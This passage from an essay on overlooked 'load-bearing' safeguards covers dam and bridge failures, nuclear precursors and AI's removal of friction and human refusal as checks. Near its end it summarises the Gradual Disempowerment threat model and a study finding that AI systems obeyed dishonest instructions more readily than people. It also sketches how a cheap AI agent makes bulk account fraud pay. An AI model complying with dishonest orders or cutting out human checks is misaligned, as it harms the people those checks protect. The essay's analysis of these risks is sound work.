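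The federal regulator then made the dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, hire six outside specialists to explain what went wrong that February. According to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), part of the main chute broke up on 7 February while carrying about 52,500 cubic feet of water a second, though it had carried about 160,000 in 1997. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage and then reopened them only partly, so the lake kept rising.

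On 11 February water went over the emergency spillway. The flow peaked the next day at a depth of 1.6 feet and about 12,500 cubic feet a second, less than 4 percent of what the spillway was supposed to handle in an extreme flood. Even so, the hillside eroded back towards the wall so quickly that officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

Minutes before that order, the operators had begun opening the main gates further. By about seven that evening the broken chute was carrying 100,000 cubic feet a second, and the overflow stopped about an hour later, so the damaged safeguard was the one that worked. Managers had been limiting the chute's flow because they feared that the river, partly blocked by debris, would flood the power station. Their dam engineers and geologists had argued for using the chute more, and the river level at the power station had been falling.

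Inspectors visited Oroville regularly for decades, but they often viewed the chute from the gates, where they couldn't see the steep lower part. The forensic team doubted that more frequent inspections would have helped. Inspectors already knew that the concrete was cracked and that surprising amounts of water came out of the drains beneath it. A 1969 report had called those flows "mystifying but probably not dangerous". Later inspectors looked for changes, found none, and came to regard both problems as normal.

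At the emergency spillway the weakness was underground, and the owner's records got less accurate over time:

- **1962:** geologists described rock that had weathered to depths of tens of feet, and warned that it would erode faster than sound rock.
- **After construction:** the final geological report left out the detailed borehole logs and opened with a description of hard, dense rock.
- **2005:** outside groups questioned whether the spillway was safe. The owner's memo replied that it stood on "bedrock that will not erode". The borehole logs attached to the memo came from the site of the wall, not the hillside below, and even they showed deep weathering.
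- **2009:** a study of likely erosion assumed 3 to 4 feet of loose material, although its own table recorded soil and weathered rock to depths of up to 36.5 feet.
- **2014:** a formal review of possible failures accepted the memo's account of the rock.

The 2014 reviewers had considered and ruled out essentially both of the failures that began in 2017. They were looking mainly for failures that would release the whole lake, which a broken chute probably wouldn't do. They also had no specialist in spillway design. Most of the other five-yearly reviews had concentrated on changes since the previous one, so a mistake made in the 1960s could go unnoticed in every one.

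During the emergency, geologists reviewed the old files and warned within days that the hillside might not hold. The evidence had already been available, but the geologists now knew what to look for because they had just watched the rock under the chute wash away. Experience elsewhere could also have helped, since a 1990 report for the US Army Corps of Engineers had found that unlined spillways could erode severely at less than a tenth of their maximum flood.

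### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

Oroville's reviewers did the analysis but gave it a false fact about the rock. In Baltimore nobody had done the analysis.

The Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in 1977. On 26 March 2024, the 984-foot container ship *Dali* lost power and steering because of a loose signal wire and hit one of the two piers beside the shipping channel. Much of the bridge collapsed and six road workers died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*.

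Inspectors had found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023, with its pier protection in place and functioning properly. They checked the protection's condition but not whether its 1970s design could stop a modern ship. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes how the *Blue Nagoya*, about a tenth as heavy as the *Dali*, lost its steering and struck the same pier in 1980. The fender around the pier stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the owner rebuilt the fender to the original specification. The accident showed that the fender was load-bearing, but it gave little evidence that the same design could stop a ship ten times as heavy.

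A method for estimating the danger had existed since 1991, when the American association of state highway officials, AASHTO, published it. For each pier and each class of ship, the engineer multiplies five numbers:

1. the number of such ships that pass each year
2. the probability that a ship goes off course
3. the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier
4. the probability that the impact brings the bridge down
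5. an adjustment for anything that might block the ship first, such as an island

Adding up the results gives the expected number of collapses a year. AASHTO's limit for the most important bridges is 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years. The NTSB did the calculation after the accident, using recent traffic, and got 0.0029, almost 30 times the limit, or about one collapse in 340 years. AASHTO had advised owners to assess their older bridges this way, but nobody could require them to, and the Maryland Transportation Authority had never done so.

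In a statement carried by CBS News, the authority said that "hundreds of thousands of vessels transited under the Key Bridge without incident". Even leaving aside the *Blue Nagoya*, that is weak evidence that the bridge was safe. If 200,000 ships had passed without causing a collapse, then by the rule of three, the collapse rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000 passages. At the 3,775 passages recorded in 2023, that is a 5.7 percent risk per year, more than 500 times the limit. The bridge's 47 years without a collapse also barely distinguish a dangerous bridge from an acceptable one. The probability of such a record would be 87 percent at the rate the NTSB calculated and 99.5 percent at the limit.

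The calculation needed no information from the accident, so the authority could have done it beforehand and learned that the bridge was far over the limit. Even then, it might not have strengthened the piers in time. The collapse doesn't prove that the NTSB's figure was right, since a single event is compatible with many different rates.

The NTSB identified 68 other bridges, with 30 owners, that dated from before the method came into use and had no assessment based on recent traffic. It asked the owners to do the calculation. By 25 November 2025, the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* listed these results:

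| Result | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Over the limit | 14 |
| Under the limit | 22 |
| Still calculating | 32 |

Of the 36 bridges with a result, 14 (39 percent) were over the limit, including the Benjamin Franklin Bridge in Philadelphia and both spans of Maryland's Bay Bridge. The owners did the calculations, and the NTSB has not checked them. All 14 bridges were still standing, and their owners could have described their records much as Maryland had.

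### Nuclear precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each reported event came to a disaster, so it can learn from events in which nobody was hurt. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The commission uses the programme to find the events most likely to have led to severe reactor core damage "if additional failures had occurred".

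For a sudden event such as a power cut, the calculation works roughly like this:

1. Take a risk model of the plant, built from fault trees like the one for the fire sprinklers.
2. Treat the event as certain, along with every failure that actually occurred.
3. Give everything else its usual probability of failure, even if it worked on the day.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the combinations of further failures that would damage the core.

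The conditional core damage probability is the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, given what had already gone wrong. The third step keeps good luck from lowering the estimate. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and has two emergency generators that each fail 5 percent of the time, plus a last backup that fails 1 percent of the time. If the three fail independently, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 40,000. If one generator was already broken that day, the probability is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The second event was twenty times as dangerous, even if power came back in both cases.

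On 24 July 2024, one of the reactors at the South Texas plant lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives this event a conditional core damage probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. The UCS's *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that three events between 1969 and 2005, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, had such probabilities above 1 in 10.

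When a standby safeguard turns out to have been broken, analysts calculate how much extra risk built up while it was out of action. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved emergency generators or their supporting equipment, and the plants were exposed for between 93 and 274 days. The formula for average unavailability describes hidden failures like these.

The number of precursors is less informative than their probabilities. American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period of the programme, but two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the combined risk. The cut-off for counting an event as a precursor also varies by plant. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 had a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than that of the South Texas power cut. It didn't count as a precursor because Waterford's cut-off was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

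Hunter concludes from the lack of any significant upward trend that the industry's risk management and the regulator's oversight are working. That seems too confident, because so much of the risk is in two events that a real increase could easily go undetected for a decade. Generator failures in the last three years also equalled the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The probabilities depend on the plant models, so they exclude any route to an accident that the models omit.

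### When a near miss reassures people

Most organisations respond to a near miss without calculating anything. They see that nothing terrible happened and may become more confident. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had taken questionable shortcuts. The manager's decisions were always the same, but for some participants the mission succeeded, for others it failed, and for others only luck kept a problem from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed.

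Other participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on when there might be a severe dust storm. Those who were also told that the rover had come through similar conditions undamaged were more likely to choose to drive on than those who weren't. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made the danger feel smaller, even though participants knew the odds.

A safe outcome can reasonably provide some comfort. If someone is unsure whether the chance of disaster is 5 percent or 20 percent, one safe trip favours the lower figure by 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. That should shift their estimate only slightly, and when the chance is already known, as it was for the rover, a safe trip shouldn't change it at all.

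Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) later found in experiments that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. A near-miss form could therefore have fields for what stopped the accident and what would have stopped it if that had failed. The answers would also help a reviewer find load-bearing safeguards, particularly where the second answer is "nothing".

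Most of these choices were about imagined situations, so they don't show how large the effect is among people who run real plants. Something similar may have happened at Oroville, where the chute survived each season with its cracks and heavy drain flows, and people stopped asking about them.

### What investigators overlook

Investigators usually find failures more easily than safeguards that worked, because a safeguard that worked may leave no trace. The Oroville team set out to explain the damage and the missed opportunities to prevent it, and a reader has to piece together from its chronology that the broken chute lowered the lake.

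The same is true of near misses. In the three-layer example, the first layer stopped 900 of the 1,000 events, but the factory probably recorded only the few that got further. If so, the first layer won't appear in the files, even though removing it would raise the number of accidents from one to ten, just as removing either of the others would. By-product safeguards are especially likely to be missing, since a clerk who queries a strange order and hears no more about it is unlikely to file a near-miss report.

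Investigators' findings also depend on what they know. Alvi (2023) observes in *Human Factors in Dam Failures* that investigations of dam failures have typically focused on physical causes, which is understandable given engineers' training. Alvi was the human factors specialist on the Oroville team, which looked well beyond physical causes. The team interviewed more than 75 people and found overconfidence, cost pressure and a poor relationship between two of the owner's divisions.

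But the team also described several of these problems as typical of large dam owners, most of whose dams have not failed. Suppose eight in ten dams that fail have complacent owners, and so do seven in ten dams that don't fail. Learning that a dam's owner is complacent should then raise our estimate of the odds of failure by only about 14 percent. An investigator who visits only failed dams will see complacency at most of them and may take it for the main cause.

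Hindsight makes this mistake easier to make. The team tried to guard against it but still called the chute's failure "inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with the chute having carried three times as much water twenty years earlier. The team's comparison of Oroville's design with those of 110 other spillway chutes from the same period is more convincing. Only about 8 percent of those chutes had drains that cut into the concrete slab, and none had drains that took up as much of the slab's thickness as Oroville's did. Many of Oroville's other features were common at the time, so the comparison gives owners of similar dams a specific weakness to look for.

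## Checks that rest on effort and cost

Some safeguards are only friction, meaning the time, effort, money or annoyance that an action involves. Friction is usually a by-product safeguard. Few organisations make a form tedious to keep people out, so when software fills in the form, nobody counts the tedium as a lost protection.

Friction can deter a harmful act by making it too expensive. A government that wanted to read everyone's letters once had to pay thousands of clerks, some of whom might have refused. Friction also limits demands on people's attention. A professor can answer letters from strangers only while few strangers write. Friction makes some signals credible too. For example, a handwritten thank-you note shows that the writer took the time. And it keeps generous rules workable. A shop can refund anyone who asks if asking is enough trouble to deter people without a good reason.

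The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, includes the note and the refund among his examples of load-bearing friction. He doesn't think most friction is load-bearing, and by default he wants less of it, because paperwork and phone calls waste time and leave useful things undone. But where friction does support a rule or a habit, he expects removing it to cause trouble, though not always immediately. People can be slow to take advantage of a newly easy action and then do so quickly, so a first year without trouble is little evidence that removing the friction was safe.

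His essay offers mechanisms and examples rather than measurements. A small calculation shows how much friction could be doing without anyone noticing.

### An office that can read 100 applications

Suppose a town office gives $1,000 grants for neighbourhood projects. Its staff can read 100 applications a year. They approve half of the strong projects they read and, by mistake, 5 percent of the weak ones. Writing an application takes four hours. Applicants value their time at $25 an hour, so applying costs them $100.

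Someone with a strong project can expect $500 on average and applies, while someone with a weak project can expect only $50 and doesn't apply. If 80 people have strong projects and 1,920 have weak ones, the office receives 80 applications and reads them all.

Then new software cuts the writing time to four minutes, worth $1.67. If everyone applies, the office can read only one application in twenty, chosen at random. A weak applicant can then expect $2.50, which is still more than $1.67, so all 2,000 people apply.

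| | Four hours each | Four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 80 | 2,000 |
| Applications read | 80 | 100 |
| Strong projects among those read | 80 | 4 |
| Strong projects funded | 40 | 2 |
| Weak projects funded | 0 | about 5 |
| Applicants' total time | 320 hours | 133 hours |

The staff judge projects as well as before. Most of the sorting had happened before any application reached them, and they may well have credited the good results to their own judgment. A trial of slightly better software would have misled them too. Cutting the time from four hours to two and a half would not have attracted weak applicants, who stay away until applying costs less than $50.

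A real office could skim the pile first instead of choosing at random, and real applicants differ in how they value their time, so the damage would be smaller and more gradual.

### Job applications

On the website Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one addressed the job. They also measured how long applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

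Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal, on average. Those who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less.

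| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Price cut worth as much as a more tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |

The $15 figure comes from jobs posted after late March 2024. By then the average proposal score had risen, but a high score no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time to write.

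To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and then removed the safeguard, written proposals, from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information at all, whereas real employers still gave them some weight in 2024.

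*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers responded to the site's AI tool. The site launched the tool on 19 April 2023, only for workers on certain paid plans, and a difference-in-differences comparison showed that access made workers' cover letters more tailored. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and a reply rose by 22 percent. Those two figures compare the market before and after the launch, and GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the site's tool may not account for all of the change.

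Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted a large change in who gets hired but only a 1.5 percent fall in the number of people hired. Someone who tracked only the number of jobs filled would conclude that the cover letter had served no purpose.

Reputation served as a backup, but it seems to be a poor one. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, who have none yet.

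Experiments support this. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* compared evaluators' guesses about people's expertise with the facts and found that screening errors rose by the equivalent of 4 to 9 percent when candidates could use AI. The harm may depend on which part of a letter recruiters read. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters cared little about.

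### Scientific papers

Journals ration reviewers' attention too, since experts review papers for little or no pay. The editors of the management journal *Organization Science* analysed 6,957 submissions received since 2021. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions were 42 percent higher in the first 23 months of 2024–25 than in the first 23 months of 2022–23. Submissions with little AI writing fell, but AI-assisted submissions rose by more.

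Those figures alone don't prove that AI caused the growth, because people who would have submitted anyway may have started using it. A better test compared 48 business schools that had reacted strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts with 48 similar schools that hadn't. After ChatGPT came out, submissions rose significantly more from the schools that had reacted strongly, which seemed to care most about the number of papers they published.

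The editors' first screening caught much of the extra material. Before review, they rejected 44 percent of papers with little AI writing and 70 percent of those that a detector scored as mostly AI-written. Among papers that reached reviewers, about one in five of those with little AI writing received an invitation to revise, compared with one in ten of the mostly AI-written ones. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, AI use made no significant difference to the decision. So AI may not make a given author's papers worse. As in the grant office, easier writing may instead bring in more papers from authors whose work was already weaker.

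The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, reviewed 4,833 papers for 2023 and 40,458 for 2027. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) measured how much reviewers of the same paper disagreed, then simulated a conference that accepts the 32 percent of papers with the highest average scores. In the simulation, a paper that would rank in the top tenth if many people reviewed it had a 13 percent chance of rejection in 2023 and 25 percent in 2027.

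Between 2026 and 2027, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32 percent fell by 5.4 percentage points. Noisier ratings explain only 0.7 of those points. The other 4.7 came from two changes the conference made to cope. It collected about three reviews per paper instead of four, and it used a rating scale with four levels instead of six. Returning to the 2026 number of reviews would take about 50 more person-years of work and recover less than half of the loss.

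Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell from their data whether AI caused the jump in submissions, and other research is inconclusive. Kusumegi and others (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and linked AI use to 36 to 60 percent more papers per author, depending on the website. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a serious objection in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. The study counted authors as AI users from the first time a detector flagged one of their papers, and authors who are already writing more papers are more likely to have one flagged. Simulations produced similar increases even when AI had no effect.

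AI has also made reviews easier to write. A detector classified about 21 percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the overlap between criticisms in different reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0 percent in 2026 to 21.3 percent in 2027. If reviewers are consulting similar AI systems, three reviews may provide little more information than one, much as one power cut can disable two barriers.

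### Lawsuits without a lawyer

Americans have had a right to represent themselves in federal court since before the Bill of Rights. The courts can't turn away cases filed without a lawyer in bulk, and they aren't getting more judges to hear them. The right was easier to accommodate when suing without a lawyer was so hard that few people tried.

Anand Shah and Joshua Levy's *Pro Se Automation* tests whether AI has changed this, using more than 4.5 million civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners, and 46 million entries in the courts' records. The self-represented share stayed near 11 percent until 2022 (404 Media, *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*) and has since reached 16.8 percent (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Generated Pro Se Litigation Floods Dockets*, 2026). Each case also includes more motions, which makes more work for judges.

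*The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found a nearly identical rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent. In the types of case it examined most closely, 13.9 percent of recent complaints that didn't use a standard form were flagged as probably AI-written.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy neglected other causes, such as the economy, and relied on doubtful detection software. The numbers partly support the objection. If other lawsuits held steady, a rise from 11.33 to 16.94 percent means about 37 percent of today's self-represented cases are additional. Even if AI caused every complaint the second study flagged, those complaints would account for well under half of the increase. But people can also ask AI how to sue and then write the complaint themselves, which no detector would catch. AI is probably one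 cause of the rise, but its share is unknown.

### Attacks that did not pay

In security, unlike in these cases, friction holds back people who mean harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm each year despite weak passwords and careless habits. They answered that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth.

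Suppose the dog's name opens one account in a thousand and each success brings in $2,000, an average of $2 per person targeted. If finding each name takes $5 worth of work, the thief loses $3 a person and gives up. If an AI agent finds it for five cents, the thief makes $1.95 a person and can steal $2 million from 1,000 customers by targeting a million. The bank's security question was just as weak before, but it had a clean record because the attack cost too much, and the bank neither controlled nor measured that cost.

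In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

This fits Florêncio and Herley's argument. If cost was holding attackers back, making attacks cheaper should lead to more attacks of familiar kinds against familiar weaknesses. Two or three months of reports can't establish the cause, and victims and investigators may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement. But an organisation that skipped basic precautions for years without an incident now has less reason to trust its record.

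The same economics can help defenders, who don't have to make every attack impossible. Suppose the bank holds unusual transfers for a day and recovers 99 percent of the stolen money. The thief's income then falls to two cents a person, less than the five cents the attack costs. Mowshowitz similarly argues that complete protection against determined fraudsters costs far too much, so it is better to impose enough friction that they don't bother.

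### People whom friction shuts out

Suppose the town also had 40 people with strong projects who never applied because they couldn't spare four hours. The office would have no record of them, so its old system would look better than it was. Effort requirements favor people who have time and know how to fill in forms, and they aren't always the people with the best claims.

William Gao notes in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* that language barriers, for example, keep people from using public services and taking part in politics, and that the European Union and Canada now use AI translation to lower them. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a self-represented litigant named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, calls AI "a game changer" for drafting and filing legal briefs. Some research suggests that AI has had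 little effect on how such cases end, but a court that made filing as hard as it used to be would also shut out people with valid claims.

AI can also increase the attention available for reviewing. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI research association, gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers an AI review alongside the human ones, in less than a day. Participants often preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025 in which an AI system suggested improvements to 18,946 reviews. Reviewers revised about a quarter of these, making them clearer and more informative.

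*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes an American air-quality rule that took three years to change one number and required officials to process 700,000 comments. Caputo suggests that AI could help agencies work through comments and claims, and help courts and the public check the resulting decisions.

### Cheaper ways to do the same work

Where some friction is necessary, Mowshowitz prefers charges to hassle, because a fee goes to somebody else while time spent on a form is lost. Suppose the grant office keeps the four-minute form but asks for a $60 deposit, which it returns to anyone whose project it approves. A weak applicant would expect to win $50 and lose $57, so would not apply. A strong applicant would lose $30 on average, much less than the $100 of time the old form took.

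If the 40 people who lacked the time now also apply, the office receives 120 applications and keeps about $3,600, which could pay someone to read the extra 20. The proposal works much less well for anyone who doesn't have $60. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) suggests using submission fees similarly, to reward reviewers.

Limits on the number of submissions avoid the problem of unequal wealth. Lawford (2026) compares quotas with submission fees in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, using a model where authors know which of their own papers are best. The fee works better if everyone reacts to it the same way, because it lets someone with many good papers submit them all, but a quota works better if some authors are much more sensitive to fees than others. As papers become more abundant, the fee has to rise to keep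 the number of submissions down, and it can eventually price some authors out.

Authors seem able to rank their own papers. Lawford cites a study in which their rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. In another study, authors put their chance of acceptance at 70 percent when it was about 25 percent, but a quota only requires them to rank their papers, not to predict acceptance. On 1 October 2026 the preprint website arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, after submissions had nearly doubled in two years.

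A quota also needs an identity check, or one person can submit under ten names. People will also adapt to it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that applicants who can't send more submissions may put more into each one, which increases the reading load even though the count stays the same. The journal *California Management Review* had submission caps, found them insufficient, and added a fee in September 2026.

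Reviewers can also change what they reward. In the model in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), committing to ignore a paper's polish becomes more valuable as polish gets easier to produce. But reviewers who do this lose whatever information the polish still carried.

Removing a delay can also remove a safeguard. Economists have long observed that slow decisions discourage authors from sending weak papers to journals, because they would wait a long time and probably be rejected. A journal that uses AI to decide in a week may therefore attract more weak papers, even if its reviews are as good as before.

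None of these replacements does everything that effort did. A deposit would cut the number of applications on Freelancer.com, but an employer still couldn't tell which applicants had read the job post. The employer might need a short paid trial to find that out.

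## Checks that rest on human participation

When software takes over a job, it can remove people as well as friction. People who do a job can refuse part of it, and an institution that depends on them has to treat them at least tolerably. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these by-product safeguards hold up much of modern society, and that AI could remove them without anyone seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

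1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest is a side effect of the systems needing human labour and thought. A government that lives on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to educate its workers.
3. AI that replaces workers weakens both kinds of influence. People without jobs have less to spend and cannot threaten to strike, and the government needs them less.
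4. Where an institution already gains by harming people, AI can help it do so more effectively.
5. The losses spread from one system to another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules, and a government that pays everyone an income gains power over them.
6. If this continues, people may lose the ability to influence institutions at all, and eventually even to secure basic necessities.

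All of this can happen without an AI system disobeying anyone, if companies automate to keep up with their competitors and governments automate to keep up with their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues write that the protection human labour provides is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. No modern country has run without workers, so there is no example of that absence to compare with.

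Their closest comparison is with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which they say can more easily ignore their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself causes this. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. But it also still needs people to staff its ministries, army and oil platforms, so oil removed only part of the safeguard.

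### Refusing, leaking and quitting

*Liberty by Design*, an online book about democracy and AI, lists about thirty "implicit guardrails" that depend on people. Employees can quit or talk to a reporter. Soldiers rarely agree to fire on their own civilians. A conspiracy needs many people to keep quiet, and a tyrant often has to accept loyal helpers instead of able ones. The list is a good example of functional tracing, and its items are likewise only hypotheses. One is wrong as stated, since the book credits Stanislav Petrov with refusing to launch nuclear weapons, but he had no authority to launch them.

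The legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) make a similar case about the American executive branch in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They point out that officials have reasons to resist an unlawful order. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey, and they have consciences. An AI system would by default have none of these reasons.

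Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limits on a president's control have been practical, not constitutional. One person cannot direct nearly three million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. An AI system trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against them. If he is right, Congress and the courts have been relying on a safeguard that no law created.

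South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis offers some evidence of how much protection refusal provides. In December, the president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that several commanders refused orders, which it says probably prevented something worse. That is plausible, but crowds also blocked the soldiers, and lawmakers got into the building and voted within three hours to end martial law. It is hard to say what the refusals achieved on their own.

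In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a court jailed him, and the crackdown went ahead. A single refusal does little if the government can easily find someone else to carry out the order.

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth think part of the reason is that soldiers and officials are more willing to desert a government when its opponents are peaceful. But soldiers may also desert because they see that the government is losing, so some defections are probably a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it.

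Better figures exist for companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the main financial regulator 7 percent. The 17 percent may overstate what employees added, because other people would eventually have found some of those cases. It may also understate it, because employees tip off journalists and regulators, and because the fear of a leak deters some frauds.

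The same study suggests that the strength of this check depends on how the law treats whistleblowers. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. In later work, the same researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, so this safeguard misses many frauds even when the staff are human.

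### When people obeyed

Human staff have also carried out terrible orders. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen whom the Nazis sent to the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942 to shoot Jews. Their commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted at once, and others dropped out later. Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those told to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

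In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and got them out. The public learned of the massacre only in November 1969, after another soldier wrote to members of Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues correctly count My Lai among the scandals that insiders exposed, but the exposure came too late to save the victims.

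Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions full of people have committed genocide. They claim only that a regime's need for people limits how far it can go, because a regime that destroys its own workers and soldiers eventually collapses. That limit does not protect a minority whose labour the regime can do without.

These cases suggest that refusal protects people best when an abuse needs nearly everyone's cooperation. If 30 accountants have to conceal a fraud, any one of them can expose it, whereas a massacre that needs 400 willing men out of 500 can go ahead despite 100 refusals. Automation would change cases like the fraud most, by cutting the number of people who have to agree from 30 to perhaps one.

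Replacing people with software weakens this check only if the software is more obedient than they are. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people could ask either a human or an AI system to cheat on their behalf, and the AI systems were far more likely to follow fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The study shows that replacing people can weaken the check, but the cheating was minor and newer models may refuse more often, so it may not always do so.

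### Skill that fades behind good results

Many organisations plan to keep a person in charge of their AI systems, but that person is a safeguard only if they can still do the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and counted how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma when working without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

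| Colonoscopies without AI | Procedures | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use the software, and the study had no comparison group of centres without it. The fall may reflect differences between the two periods in the patients or the time of year. Another reason for doubt is that, even with the software on, doctors in the original study found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than before they had it. Either the patients had fewer adenomas in the later period, or the doctors had become worse even with help.

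Suppose the fall is real, and a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year with software that is out of order 1 percent of the time. Doctors would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients during the outages. If the software finds adenomas in an extra 2 percent of the other 9,900 patients, it helps 198 people. With those figures, the hospital should keep the software and accept the loss of skill. The loss would be much more serious if the hospital also relied on its doctors to notice what the software had missed, because it would need that skill every day.

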